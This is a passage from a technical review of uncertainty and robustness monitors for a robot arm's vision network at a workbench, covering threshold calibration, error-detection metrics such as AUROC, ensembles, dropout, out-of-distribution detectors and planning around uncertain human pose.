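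Baek treats the difference in width between the two plateaus as a way to calculate the camera's uncertainty, assuming that this uncertainty is symmetrical and linear in $k$. A simpler explanation is that the ratio divides the change in scores by the live frame's distance from the reference image, and that distance depends on the reference. Suppose the scores change by 0.6. If the live frame is 0.15 from a clean image, the ratio is 4. A reference recorded with the same camera shares the live frame's blur and colour cast, so the distance might be only 0.06, which raises the ratio to 10 with no change to the camera or the network. The width of the plateau mixes the camera's error with the network's response, and an engineer who wants the camera's error alone can measure it directly on a static scene.

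Choosing a value above the plateau can also cause the monitor to miss new disturbances. Raising $k$ from 4.2 to 11.8 suppresses alarms from camera noise, but also alarms from any new disturbance whose ratio lies between the two values. A second curve for disturbed frames would have shown how many detections are lost, but Baek introduced occlusions only in the final test.

### Checking the scale of the output

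Baek does not state how the distances in the experiment were scaled. Baek describes the output change as the distance between the network's output vectors and refers to the probability of the top class, which suggests that the outputs are probabilities. If so, the distance between two outputs has a maximum, and dividing that maximum by $k$ gives the input distance beyond which no frame can violate the condition.

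| Output and distance measure | Largest possible output change | Input distance beyond which the check cannot fail at $k = 11.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Euclidean | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities, sum of absolute differences | 2 | 0.17 |
| Probabilities, largest single difference | 1 | 0.08 |
| Raw scores | No fixed limit | None |

With any of the three measures for probabilities, the check stops working before the input distance reaches $\delta = 0.2$. In the Euclidean case, the outer 40 per cent of the radius has no effect.

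A wrong label can go unnoticed at a much smaller input distance. If the network gives the reference's label a probability of 1, the label can't change until the output has moved by $1/\sqrt2 = 0.71$, and at $k = 11.8$ the permitted change reaches 0.71 at an input distance of 0.06. To rule out an unnoticed label change anywhere within $\delta = 0.2$, $k$ would have to be below $0.71/0.2 = 3.5$, but the whole plateau lies above that. If the network's prediction for the reference is less confident, $k$ would have to be even lower.

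Baek's settings would be far more sensible for raw scores. At the edge of the radius, the settings permit a change of $11.8 \times 0.2 = 2.4$. If the winning raw score leads by 10, the label can't change until the output has moved by $10/\sqrt2 = 7.1$, so every frame with that lead that passes keeps its label. But raw scores have no natural unit, so if another network's raw scores are three times as large, $k$ has to be three times as large too. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses both scales, defining average sensitivity on probabilities and deriving a safe radius from raw scores. Copying a value of $k$ from one scale to the other gives a meaningless threshold.

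The input scale is just as uncertain. If the distances were plain Euclidean, ordinary camera noise would put nearly every live frame of a digit outside $\delta = 0.2$, leaving almost nothing to plot. Baek did obtain curves, so the distances were probably scaled, perhaps by dividing by the square root of the number of pixels. The sleeve that changed the image by 2.0 would then have a distance of $2.0/28 = 0.07$ and a permitted output change of 0.84. The check would catch the score change of 1.12 in the earlier sleeve example but miss a change of 0.69, which was enough to make the network classify the screwdriver as a bracket when the handle caught a reflection.

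### Judging 83.3 against 50.0 per cent

In the final test, the robot had to classify five images during each horizontal movement. Baek covered parts of the images with objects at random and varied the lighting. The table gives the share of wrong classifications that the system detected.

| Condition | With the combined uncertainty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusions | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Occlusions | 83.3% | 50.0% |

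The method made no difference in the undisturbed scene. With occlusions, it raised the share of errors detected by 33 percentage points, but one error in six still went unnoticed. Baek considers this a convincing demonstration, but the thesis omits several details needed to judge it.

The number of errors behind the percentages is missing. The smallest number that fits is six per condition, since 83.3 per cent is five sixths and 50.0 per cent is three sixths. In that case, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from 36 to nearly 100 per cent with the method and from 12 to 88 per cent without it. If the method had no effect, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about 27 per cent of the time. With 60 errors per condition, the intervals would be roughly 71 to 92 per cent and 37 to 63 per cent, which would be good evidence of a real difference.

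Baek does not report a false-stop rate either. An alarm that sounded at random on 83.3 per cent of all frames would also detect 83.3 per cent of the errors. Suppose the network mislabels 30 of 100 occluded frames and the monitor catches 25 of them. The monitor is useful if it also stops the arm on 7 of the 70 correct frames, but no better than the random alarm if it stops on 58.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the thesis doesn't explain how the system detected wrong classifications when it ignored the uncertainty. A better baseline would be an alarm that sounds whenever the live image differs too much from the reference, regardless of the network's output. Covering part of a picture changes many pixels, so this alarm might have caught most occlusions. If the software stopped the arm for frames outside $\delta$, part of the gain may have come from this difference test and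 not from the robustness check.

In this test, the robot classified flat images from fixed sets of classes, under the same conditions in which Baek had calibrated it. The experiment shows that the check can run on a moving arm, and it gives some reason to expect a benefit when objects hide part of the scene. The task never involved perceiving a person, so the experiment can't show how often the method would miss a hand.

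### How many recordings a limit needs

There is a more systematic way to set an alarm threshold. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, sorts the scores of recorded images that contain fire or smoke and uses one of the lowest as the threshold, so that the expected share of missed images stays below a target. For a robot, the same rule can limit false stops. The engineer collects the ratios of $n$ normal frames with correct labels, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sets $k$ to the one in position

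$$j = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding down. If a new normal frame comes from the same conditions, its ratio is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the limit is then at most $\alpha$.

For 40 frames and a target of 5 per cent, $j$ is 2, so $k$ is the second-largest ratio. For a target of 1 per cent, $j$ is 0, so 40 frames are too few to set any limit, and at least 99 are needed. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies failure alarms for robots, likewise reports that five calibration runs cannot set a 10 per cent threshold. By the same rule, five runs cannot support a target below one in six, or 17 per cent.

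The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibrations. With 40 frames and a 5 per cent target, about one calibration in 20 would produce an actual false-alarm rate above 11 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate would mean a false alarm about every three seconds from a camera that records 30 frames a second. An engineer who wanted only one false alarm an hour, with each frame judged separately, would need about 108,000 independent frames for calibration. An hour of video contains that many frames, but they are far from independent.

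Setting a limit on missed errors requires examples of wrong classifications, which are harder to collect than correct ones. A 5 per cent target requires at least 19 examples. If the network is wrong once in 200 frames, someone has to label about 3,800 frames to find 19 errors, unless the engineer deliberately causes errors by varying sleeves and lighting.

Sandireddy tested the rule on two publicly available detectors and a set of 4,306 images. With the usual fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 per cent of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 per cent. To miss only 5 per cent, the first needed a threshold of 0.277 and the second 0.420. This difference is a good reason not to reuse $k = 11.8$ on another network.

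Allowing 5 per cent of images to be missed produced false alarms on 1.2 to 3.0 per cent of images without fire or smoke. The stricter target of 1 per cent raised this to between 6.7 and 21.9 per cent. The detector had found nothing in some of the missed images, so no useful threshold could have caught them.

Both detectors met the 5 per cent target overall but missed more than 8 per cent of the images that contained only smoke. A monitor at the bench could likewise meet its target across all tools and still perform badly for the one that workers most often cover with their hands.

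The acceptable rate of false stops depends on the consequences of stopping. *RESCUE* (2026) examined an alarm that interrupts a robot's task when the robot stops making progress. The alarm caught 88 per cent of failures. It was set to produce 5 per cent false alarms but produced 7.25 per cent on new test runs. The interruptions would have been worthwhile only at a rate below about 1 per cent. That calculation considers the resources needed to complete tasks, and an engineer protecting a person's hand would accept more false stops. But the increase from 5 to 7.25 per cent is a reason to test every threshold on recordings that were not used to choose it.

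### Finding the method's limits in the logs

Baek names three limits of the method. An engineer can find signs of each in the robot's log if it records, for every frame, the time, the arm's speed, the input distance, the output change, the label and whether the monitor checked the frame.

The check is very sensitive to $\delta$, so the robot stops after small unexpected changes. In the log, these stops come in clusters. When a lamp comes on, the input distance jumps and stays at its new level, while the label remains correct. The check is strictest for frames that have hardly changed. At an input distance of 0.01 and $k = 11.8$, a change of only 0.12 in the scores violates the condition. An absolute limit on the output change avoids this.

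Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) use such a limit in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*. Their monitor compares each new input with all earlier ones and raises an alarm if a similar input produced a clearly different output. It also returns the conflicting earlier inputs, so an engineer can compare the images. For large networks and images, the search takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, which suits reviewing logs better than triggering an emergency stop. Like Baek's check, the monitor raises no alarm if the network makes the same mistake every time.

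Baek's second limitation is that $\delta$ measures how far an image is from the reference but not in which direction. An engineer can check whether direction matters by plotting output change against input distance. Direction matters if frames at the same distance fall into two separate groups. Subtracting the reference from the frames in each group shows what those frames have in common, and the engineer can then record more frames with that disturbance and set a stricter limit for it. Camera movement should be tested separately, because Durand and colleagues found systematic weaknesses when they checked networks from a verification competition against changes in the camera's viewpoint.

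The third limit is that the method mainly suits repetitive tasks in steady surroundings. Baek calls its practicability for more complex robots "highly arguable", because calibration needs long runs under controlled conditions and reference data for each arrangement of the system. The share of frames outside $\delta$ is the key figure, because the monitor skips those frames. If it skips 60 per cent of frames, a low violation rate describes only the other 40 per cent, and the dangerous frames may well be among those skipped.

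In a repetitive task, separate references for each stage can help. *ReAP* (2026) calibrates its failure alarms on successful robot runs and tests limits that vary with the time or the stage of the task. At the bench, the robot could use one reference and one $k$ while the arm reaches into the tray, and a different pair while it hands over the tool. Each stage would need its own calibration frames, so splitting 40 frames over four stages would leave ten for each.

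### When to calibrate again

Any change that alters the distances or the outputs requires a new calibration. Such changes include a new camera or lens, different exposure settings, different image cropping or resizing, a retrained network, new tools, new lamps and a higher arm speed.

Slower changes show up in the alarm rate. If an engineer has set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and reviews 500 independent frames with correct labels, about 5 should have raised an alarm. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 such reviews, so a count that high is a reasonable trigger for investigation. An unusually low count is also worth investigating, because a monitor that has stopped checking most frames produces few alarms.

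The monitor's performance depends heavily on which frames are used for the new calibration. In one set of simulated tasks, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared updating the threshold after every run with updating it only after successful ones. With updates only after successful runs, the monitor flagged 94 per cent of the failing runs and raised false alarms on 8 per cent of the others. Updating after every run cut false alarms to 0.5 per cent, but the monitor then flagged only 29 per cent of the failures, because the failures had raised the threshold. At the bench, someone therefore has to confirm each frame's label before the frame enters the calibration set.

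Regularly updating the threshold can also hide a gradual fault. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes bridge monitors that set their alarm threshold from data recorded in normal condition and update it on a schedule to follow slow changes in the environment. A robot could use the same method to follow seasonal changes in daylight. But if its lens slowly collects dust, each update would use slightly worse images as the normal reference. To prevent this, the engineer can keep the original reference images and compare every new recording with both the original and the latest ones.

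## Checking whether the signal predicts mistakes

The monitor is useful only if the network's output becomes less stable when it is wrong, no matter how carefully an engineer sets the thresholds. But a wrong output can be stable. For example, a network that outputs "no person" for every image satisfies the robustness condition even with a sensitivity bound of $k = 0$, because its output never changes, yet it would let the arm strike a worker who leaned over the tray. Real networks can fail in the same way on some inputs. A network trained without images of gloves may miss a gloved hand whether the image is bright, dim or blurred.

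The usual reply is that the network is more likely to be wrong near the decision boundary, where two labels have almost equal scores and small disturbances easily change the label. If most mistakes happen there, instability will reveal most of them, though not the gloved hand. Only measurements can show what share of mistakes happen near the boundary.

### Why stable errors stay hidden

*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines stable errors in models that read charts. A common way to check for mistakes is to redraw the chart in another style and see whether the model's answer changes. A model that always misreads a logarithmic axis passes this check because it gives the same wrong answer each time. Khanbayov and Kurban proved that adding more checks of this kind does not catch errors that don't depend on style.

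Their alternative is to change the data so that the correct answer must change by a known amount. At the bench, the robot could mirror the image. Suppose a wrist is 300 mm to the right of the centre line and the network places every wrist 50 mm too far to the right, so it reports 350 mm. To be consistent, it should report −350 mm for the mirrored image, but it reports −250 mm. The 100 mm difference exposes the error. Mirroring does not expose an error that flips with the image, such as placing every wrist 50 mm too close to the fingertips.

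In the chart experiments, some wrong answers looked reliable when only the style changed. Checks with a predictable change flagged 54 per cent of these. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier work on locating the parts of an object, in which the mismatch between the results for an image and its mirror image correlated strongly with the true error. However, a network that always answers "no person" would also pass the mirror test. An engineer could catch this fault by pasting a recorded hand into the image and checking that the network finds the hand.

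For networks that output numbers, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, derived a formula that contains the hidden error. Let $Z$ be the output for a randomly disturbed copy of the image, $Y$ the true value, $\mathbb{V}[Z]$ the variance of the output over many copies, and $C$ the distance between the average output and the true value. Then for any $t > C$,

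$$\Pr(|Z-Y| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{V}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}$$

Suppose the estimated wrist position has a standard deviation of 10 mm, and so a variance of 100 mm², and an error of 50 mm would be dangerous. If the average estimate is correct, the chance of such an error is at most $100/50^2$, or 4 per cent. If the average estimate is off by 30 mm, the limit rises to 25 per cent, and at 40 mm it reaches 100 per cent and is no longer informative. The robot can measure the variance but not $C$, the error in the average estimate, so Mi and colleagues use the variance alone. Frames with a large variance are the most dangerous only if $C$ is small or tends to grow with the variance.

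### Counting missed errors and false stops

To measure how well a signal predicts mistakes, an engineer needs recorded frames with correct labels. The engineer sorts the frames from most to least uncertain, assumes the robot stops on a chosen number of the most uncertain ones, and counts the network's errors among those frames and among the rest. In the following invented example, the network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 frames.

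| Frames stopped | Errors caught | Missed errors | False stops | Error rate in the remaining frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 42 | 8 | 158 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 48 | 2 | 452 | 0.4% |

Stopping the robot on 100 random frames would catch about 5 errors, compared with 35 here. A perfect signal would catch all 50 by stopping on 50 frames. Two errors remain even when the robot stops on half of all frames. These are the stable mistakes, and catching them by lowering the threshold further would require many more stops.

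The ROC curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct frames stopped. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises the whole ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong frame ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, so a random alarm scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.90. The 83.3 per cent detection rate in Baek's test is only the height of one point on such a curve.

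A second summary, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate in the remaining frames over every possible number of stopped frames. Lower values are better. This measure is suitable only for comparing signals on the same network and frames, because a more accurate network starts with a lower error rate.

The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can make a signal look more practical than it is. If the network were wrong on only 5 of the 1,000 frames and the curve stayed the same, catching 70 per cent of the errors would cause about 68 false stops, or about 19 for every error caught instead of 2. Consecutive frames also resemble each other, and at 30 frames a second the 50 wrong frames could all come from one incident lasting 1.7 seconds. The engineer should therefore count incidents as well as frames.

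### Sensitivity as a measure of confidence

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, altered each image in five ways: they mirrored it, blurred it horizontally, converted it to grey, raised its contrast and changed its brightness curve. They then measured how far the network's scores for each altered copy differed from those for the original.

On STL-10, a collection of photographs in 10 classes, the network labelled about 72 per cent of images correctly. Using its highest softmax score to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.807. Using the change caused by mirroring the image gave 0.809, and the other four alterations gave between 0.708 and 0.798. No single alteration was therefore much better than the score the network already provides.

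Bahat and Shakhnarovich did better by training a second, small network to recognise the classifier's errors. They took the 5 to 20 classes that ranked highest for the original image and gave the network the raw scores of those classes for the original and all five copies. They trained it on labelled images that the classifier had not seen in training.

| Images | Highest softmax score | Trained detector, original image only | Trained detector, original and five copies |
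|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 10 classes | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |

On CIFAR-100, nearly half the improvement came from using the ten highest scores for the original image instead of only the top one, which takes no extra runs of the classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, adding the five copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875.

The altered copies helped more with unfamiliar objects. In ten experiments, Bahat and Shakhnarovich left two classes out of training and then tested how well the detector found images that were either from those classes or mislabelled. The average AUROC was 0.715 for the softmax score, 0.716 for the trained detector without altered copies and 0.762 with them. A tool brought from home would be a comparable case at the bench. An AUROC of 0.762 still means many missed errors or many false stops.

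Mi and colleagues tested networks that output numbers, which usually come without a confidence score to compare against. One network estimated the distance to every point in an indoor photograph. They added random noise inside the network, ran it eight times and used the variance as the uncertainty. Across images, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error. Mirroring the image, which takes only two runs, gave 0.60. Across individual pixels, the correlations were only 0.29 with noise and 0.21 with mirroring, so both methods were much better at identifying images with large errors than at locating the errors within an image. A robot that needs the position of one wrist has to know whether the estimate is reliable at that part of the image.

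The disturbances also have to be mild enough that the network still works. Mi and colleagues did not rotate the indoor photographs by 90 degrees, because the network relies on floors being at the bottom. For the same reason, an engineer should not mirror an image if the network has to tell left hands from right.

Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, reached a correlation of 0.47 across the indoor images. The network had only one dropout layer, near its output, and Mi and colleagues expected that retraining it with dropout farther from the output would give a result comparable to their own. They also tested two versions of a network that sharpens images, each trained with a different objective. A network trained to predict its own error had the lowest correlation of all methods for one version, 0.48, and the highest for the other, 0.62.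 A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold for another.

Another way to test stability is to disturb the model instead of its input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, consider classifiers that learn a joint probability $p(c, f)$ for each class $c$ and set of features $f$. They ask how large a share $\varepsilon$ of the learned distribution one could replace with any other distribution before the predicted class changes. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two highest joint probabilities, the answer is

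$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Suppose the joint probabilities are 0.06 for screwdriver, 0.02 for bracket and zero for other classes. Then $\Delta$ is 0.04, and the label stays the same under any replacement of less than 3.8 per cent. For a rare combination of features, the probabilities might be 0.0006 and 0.0002. The classifier's confidence in "screwdriver" is 75 per cent in both cases, but the limit for the rare combination is only 0.04 per cent. This measure can therefore fall for unfamiliar features even when the classifier's confidence doesn't.

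Detavernier and De Bock compared robustness measures with the usual uncertainty measures on artificial data, using training sets of 25 to 100 examples and 1,000 test cases. The robustness measures kept working well when training data were scarce or differed from the test data, while the usual uncertainty measures became worse. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) then used 14 real datasets. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier, a robustness measure that disturbs the model's individual parameters gave the best ranking on 6 of the 14. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, it gave the best ranking on 9.

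The datasets were small tables, such as credit applications, with no images. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that predict class probabilities directly, as most neural classifiers do. The results support disturbing a model when training data are poor, but they are not evidence about adding noise to camera frames.

### What instability adds to the network's own score

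Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the decision-boundary argument directly. They showed that if a disturbance changes the label, the score margin $m$, which is the gap between the two highest logits, must satisfy

$$m \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta z\|$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in all the logits. For example, a margin of 2 disappears if the winning logit falls by 1 and its rival rises by 1, which is a change of length $\sqrt2$. Labels therefore change mostly on frames with a small margin, where errors are also common. This confirms the link between instability and error, but the network's normal output already contains the margin. Disturbing the image adds information only if, among frames with the same scores, the wrong ones move further than the correct ones.

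Kalita and Singh disturbed each image in six mild ways: a 2-degree rotation, slight changes of brightness and contrast, weak noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combined the share of disturbed copies that kept their label with the average change in confidence. They also grouped images by margin and checked whether a larger change in the logits indicated an error within each group. On clean images it barely did, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

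| Networks | Highest softmax score | Score margin | Consistency score | Share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained for the task | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained for the task | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

All figures are AUROCs for detecting errors. The consistency score needs seven runs per image, and on a laptop GPU it took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. If one run takes 2 milliseconds, that is 16 to 30 milliseconds per frame. The margin gives a better result with no extra computing time. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) points to the same cause in models that answer questions about images. Answers that stay the same when the image is changed also tend to stay the same when the question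 is reworded, mainly because both kinds of stability depend on confidence.

Averaging worked better than measuring disagreement. For the fully trained networks, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, versus 0.920 for the original image alone. Averaging did not help in another group of 13 networks. It may still explain part of Bahat and Shakhnarovich's improvement, since their detector received the top class scores for every copy and could average them.

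Under four kinds of strong noise, the consistency score predicted mistakes better than the margin, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher. Checking only whether the label changed after blurring worked best, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so if the label changes afterwards, the noise had probably determined the original label. For images that were already blurred, the consistency score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

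An engineer can benefit from this only if they know what kind of disturbance to expect. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on labelled images with other kinds of noise, its AUROC on a new kind of noise rose by 0.067, but it rose by only 0.002 when the training images had blur, weather effects and other disturbances that weren't noise.

Baek's check differs from these tests because it compares the live frame with a stored reference whose correct label the engineer knows. This extra information could reveal a tool that the network confidently mislabels. Kalita and Singh's results are evidence against disturbing copies of the current frame, but they don't show whether a stored reference helps. A fair test of Baek's check would compare it with the score margin on the same frames.

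Kalita and Singh also found that a network's predictions can be stable but wrong. Networks that classified retinal scans were right only about 63 per cent of the time, but gave more than 90 per cent of disturbed copies the same label as the original. One network correctly labelled only 12 per cent of the scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as its other labels. Scans showing drusen made up 8 per cent of the training images but a quarter of the test images.

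To test whether rarity in training was the cause, they removed 98 per cent of the training images for two classes of ordinary photographs. The network's recognition rate for those classes fell from 77 to 9 per cent, but the share of labels that survived the disturbances fell only from 87 to 82 per cent. If gloved hands are rare in a robot's training images, its monitor may likewise fail to flag the network's mistakes on them. Adjusting the retinal networks' scores for the true class frequencies raised the average recognition rate for drusen from 14 to 53 per cent. This adjustment helps when an engineer knows how often each class occurs at the bench.

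The same inequality also lets an engineer use disturbed copies to set a threshold before the robot starts work. The engineer disturbs a set of unlabelled frames, records $\sqrt2$ times the largest logit change for each, and uses the earlier ranking rule for $k$ to choose a threshold with a risk of 5 per cent. During operation the robot only checks whether the margin exceeds that threshold, which takes no extra runs. The chance that a frame passes and one of the tested disturbances would still change its label is at most 5 per cent, provided that the new frames come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

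This limit held in all 84 test runs. On average 23 per cent of images passed, and 98.9 per cent of those had the correct label, compared with 82.6 per cent of the rest. The method is therefore good at picking out the safest frames, but about 1 in 90 images that passed still had the wrong label. The share that passed varied widely, from 1.2 per cent for convolutional networks on small photographs to 63.5 per cent for transformers on larger ones.

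### Ensembles, dropout and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty. Five networks need five runs per frame and five rounds of training. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the benefit diminished beyond five networks or four runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Some engineers save time by sharing most layers and training several versions of only the last layer, but in Kalita and Singh's tests, five last layers had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for one.

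Networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout for predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.9 per cent against dropout's 4.5 per cent. But it underestimated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, measured by how often its predicted ranges contained the true value, while dropout achieved full coverage. All ten networks erred in the same direction, and the spread of their predictions cannot reveal a shared error.

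Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, but that network must contain dropout layers, and results vary widely. *SpatialUQ* (2026) compared 14 methods on 25,596 chest X-rays, counting the quarter of images with the largest score errors as failures. Dropout detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than chance. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared dropout with test-time augmentation, which runs the network on altered copies of the image. Augmentation detected errors better in all 24 comparisons, which used two, four or six runs of each method. Dropout also performed worse when it affected only the final part of the network, a weakness that Mi and colleagues had suspected.

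However, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found dropout best on two of three sets of brain recordings, with median AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.74. The task was to recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers. Brain recordings and chest X-rays are both very different from workbench images, so an engineer should test dropout on the robot's own images before relying on it or rejecting it.

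Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare the live image with the training data. A common one takes the list of numbers $h$ from the network's last hidden layer and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly differ. The method takes a single run, but the engineer needs access to the network's internal values. In the X-ray comparison, the method's AUROC was 0.780, far higher than dropout's.

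The distance performed less well in Kalita and Singh's tests. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, it detected pictures of house numbers about as well as the softmax score, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.890. It was worse at detecting photographs of other everyday objects, with 0.801 against 0.853. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that several detectors placed slightly altered training-type images close to normal ones, and butterflies and handwritten digits further away.

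A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input. If a worker's new jacket looks unfamiliar but the network still locates both wrists correctly, stopping the robot is a false stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar in the first place, because a network's features can ignore the detail that is new.

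### Gloves, hidden hands and glare

None of these experiments involved people at a workbench. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from how each method works.

| Signal | Runs per frame | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score or margin | 1 | Confusion between two known classes | Gloves or other clothing that the network confidently misreads |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 1 plus the number of copies | Strong noise, if one alteration reduces it | Hidden hands, glare and stable errors on rare clothing |
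| Average score over altered copies | 1 plus the number of copies | Unclear images of familiar objects | Hidden hands and glare |
| Ensemble | About 5, with 5 networks | Clothing on which the networks guess differently | Hidden hands, if all the networks learned the same guess |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 4 or more | Gaps in training, for some networks | Any of the three, depending on where the dropout layers are |
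| Distance from training data | 1 | New clothing and severe glare | Hidden hands in an otherwise ordinary pose |

Glare is a problem for altered copies because it destroys information before the network receives the image. If a reflection turns a patch completely white, brightening the image leaves the patch white, and blurring hardly changes its interior. A fingertip hidden by the glare is therefore missing from every copy. Comparing the live image with a stored reference helps because the white patch makes the two differ strongly.

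A hidden hand causes a similar failure. When a worker reaches behind a box, the network may place the wrist where wrists usually are in that posture. The box hides the wrist in every altered copy of the image, and several networks trained on the same poses may all predict the same position. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag the frame, because workers often stand behind boxes.

### When to combine signals

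Combining signals is worthwhile when they miss errors on different frames. Suppose two signals each catch 35 of the 50 errors in the earlier example and cause 65 false stops, and the robot stops if either raises an alarm. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9 per cent of the errors, or 4 to 5 of the 50, and there are about 126 false stops. One signal used alone, with its threshold lowered until it caused 158 false stops, would still miss 8 errors. But if both signals miss the same 15 errors, adding the second can only add false stops.

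The margin and label stability (the share of labels kept) are a poor pair to combine for this reason. Kalita and Singh found an average correlation of 0.55 between them, which fell to 0.07 after accounting for the softmax score. Adding label stability to a model that already used the score and the margin changed its AUROC by 0.001. But on the chest X-rays, a combination of four signals reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.784 for the best single signal.

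Detavernier and De Bock (2026) ranked cases by a weighted average of their positions under an uncertainty measure and a robustness measure. For naive Bayes, combining uncertainty with the simpler robustness measure beat either measure alone on 8 of 14 datasets, usually by less than 0.01 in average accuracy. When data are scarce, the weights can be chosen badly. On a dataset of student grades, the procedure gave all the weight to uncertainty when nearly all of it should have gone to the robustness of the individual parameters, and the combination performed worse than robustness alone.

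At the bench, the score margin and the distance from the training data are a sensible first pair, because a single run provides both and they respond to different problems. A pose network has no margin, so its designers would need to replace it with a predicted scatter or the spread over a few copies of the network. Either pair is unlikely to reveal a hidden hand, so the robot also needs a view from another angle. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that maps each object detected in one camera's image onto the other's and treats a missing match as a possible missed detection. This check fails if both cameras miss the hand, so the cameras should be far enough apart that one box cannot block both views. They also describe a monitor that checks whether an estimated body shape lines up with the person in the image, which could expose a stable error in the estimate of a visible arm.

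Adding a blurred copy of the image requires one more run of the network. It is worth adding if dim light makes the camera noisy and the engineer has labelled frames from those conditions to test it on.

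## Estimating uncertainty about a person's position and movement

An error in a person's estimated position, unlike a wrong label, has a size and a direction, and the person keeps moving while the robot reacts. Designers who follow ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines, assume that any part of the body may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. At that speed, a hand travels 0.6 metres in the 0.3 seconds that a robot arm might take to stop. The system therefore needs to estimate the region that could contain the hand until the robot arm is at rest.

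### Planning around an uncertain prediction

In *Uncertainty-Assisted Image-Processing for Human-Robot Close Collaboration*, Sajedi, Liu and colleagues (2022) treated a network that detects people in images as a sensor, and argued that robot motion control should include the network's uncertainty. They used Bayesian neural networks, which have probability distributions in place of fixed weights, and trained additional models to refine the predictions. On a benchmark of hand images, their framework raised the mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, by 4.7 per cent. This measures accuracy within the image, so it doesn't show the distance between the hand and the robot arm.

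Three members of the group, Liu, Liang and Zheng (2023), then built uncertainty into a motion planner for a robot arm working beside a person to take apart old hard disks. A network predicted the person's arm movement for the next 2 seconds. The researchers ran the network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout and drew a danger zone of two standard deviations around the average prediction. If the robot's planned posture came too close to the zone, the planner chose another posture that kept the gripper on its path.

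The robot began to move aside after 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds when it reacted only to the current position of the person's arm. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the danger zone, so the prediction alone may explain most of the gain. On 400 arm poses, the uncertainty rose and fell with the true error at the elbow and wrist, which is better evidence for the danger zone, but Liu and colleagues did not report how often the arm stayed inside it. The ten runs took 0.48 seconds, in which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels almost a metre. A motion-capture system supplied the arm's position, so the experiment did not include the errors a network makes when finding the arm in ordinary camera images.

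### From two images to one point in space

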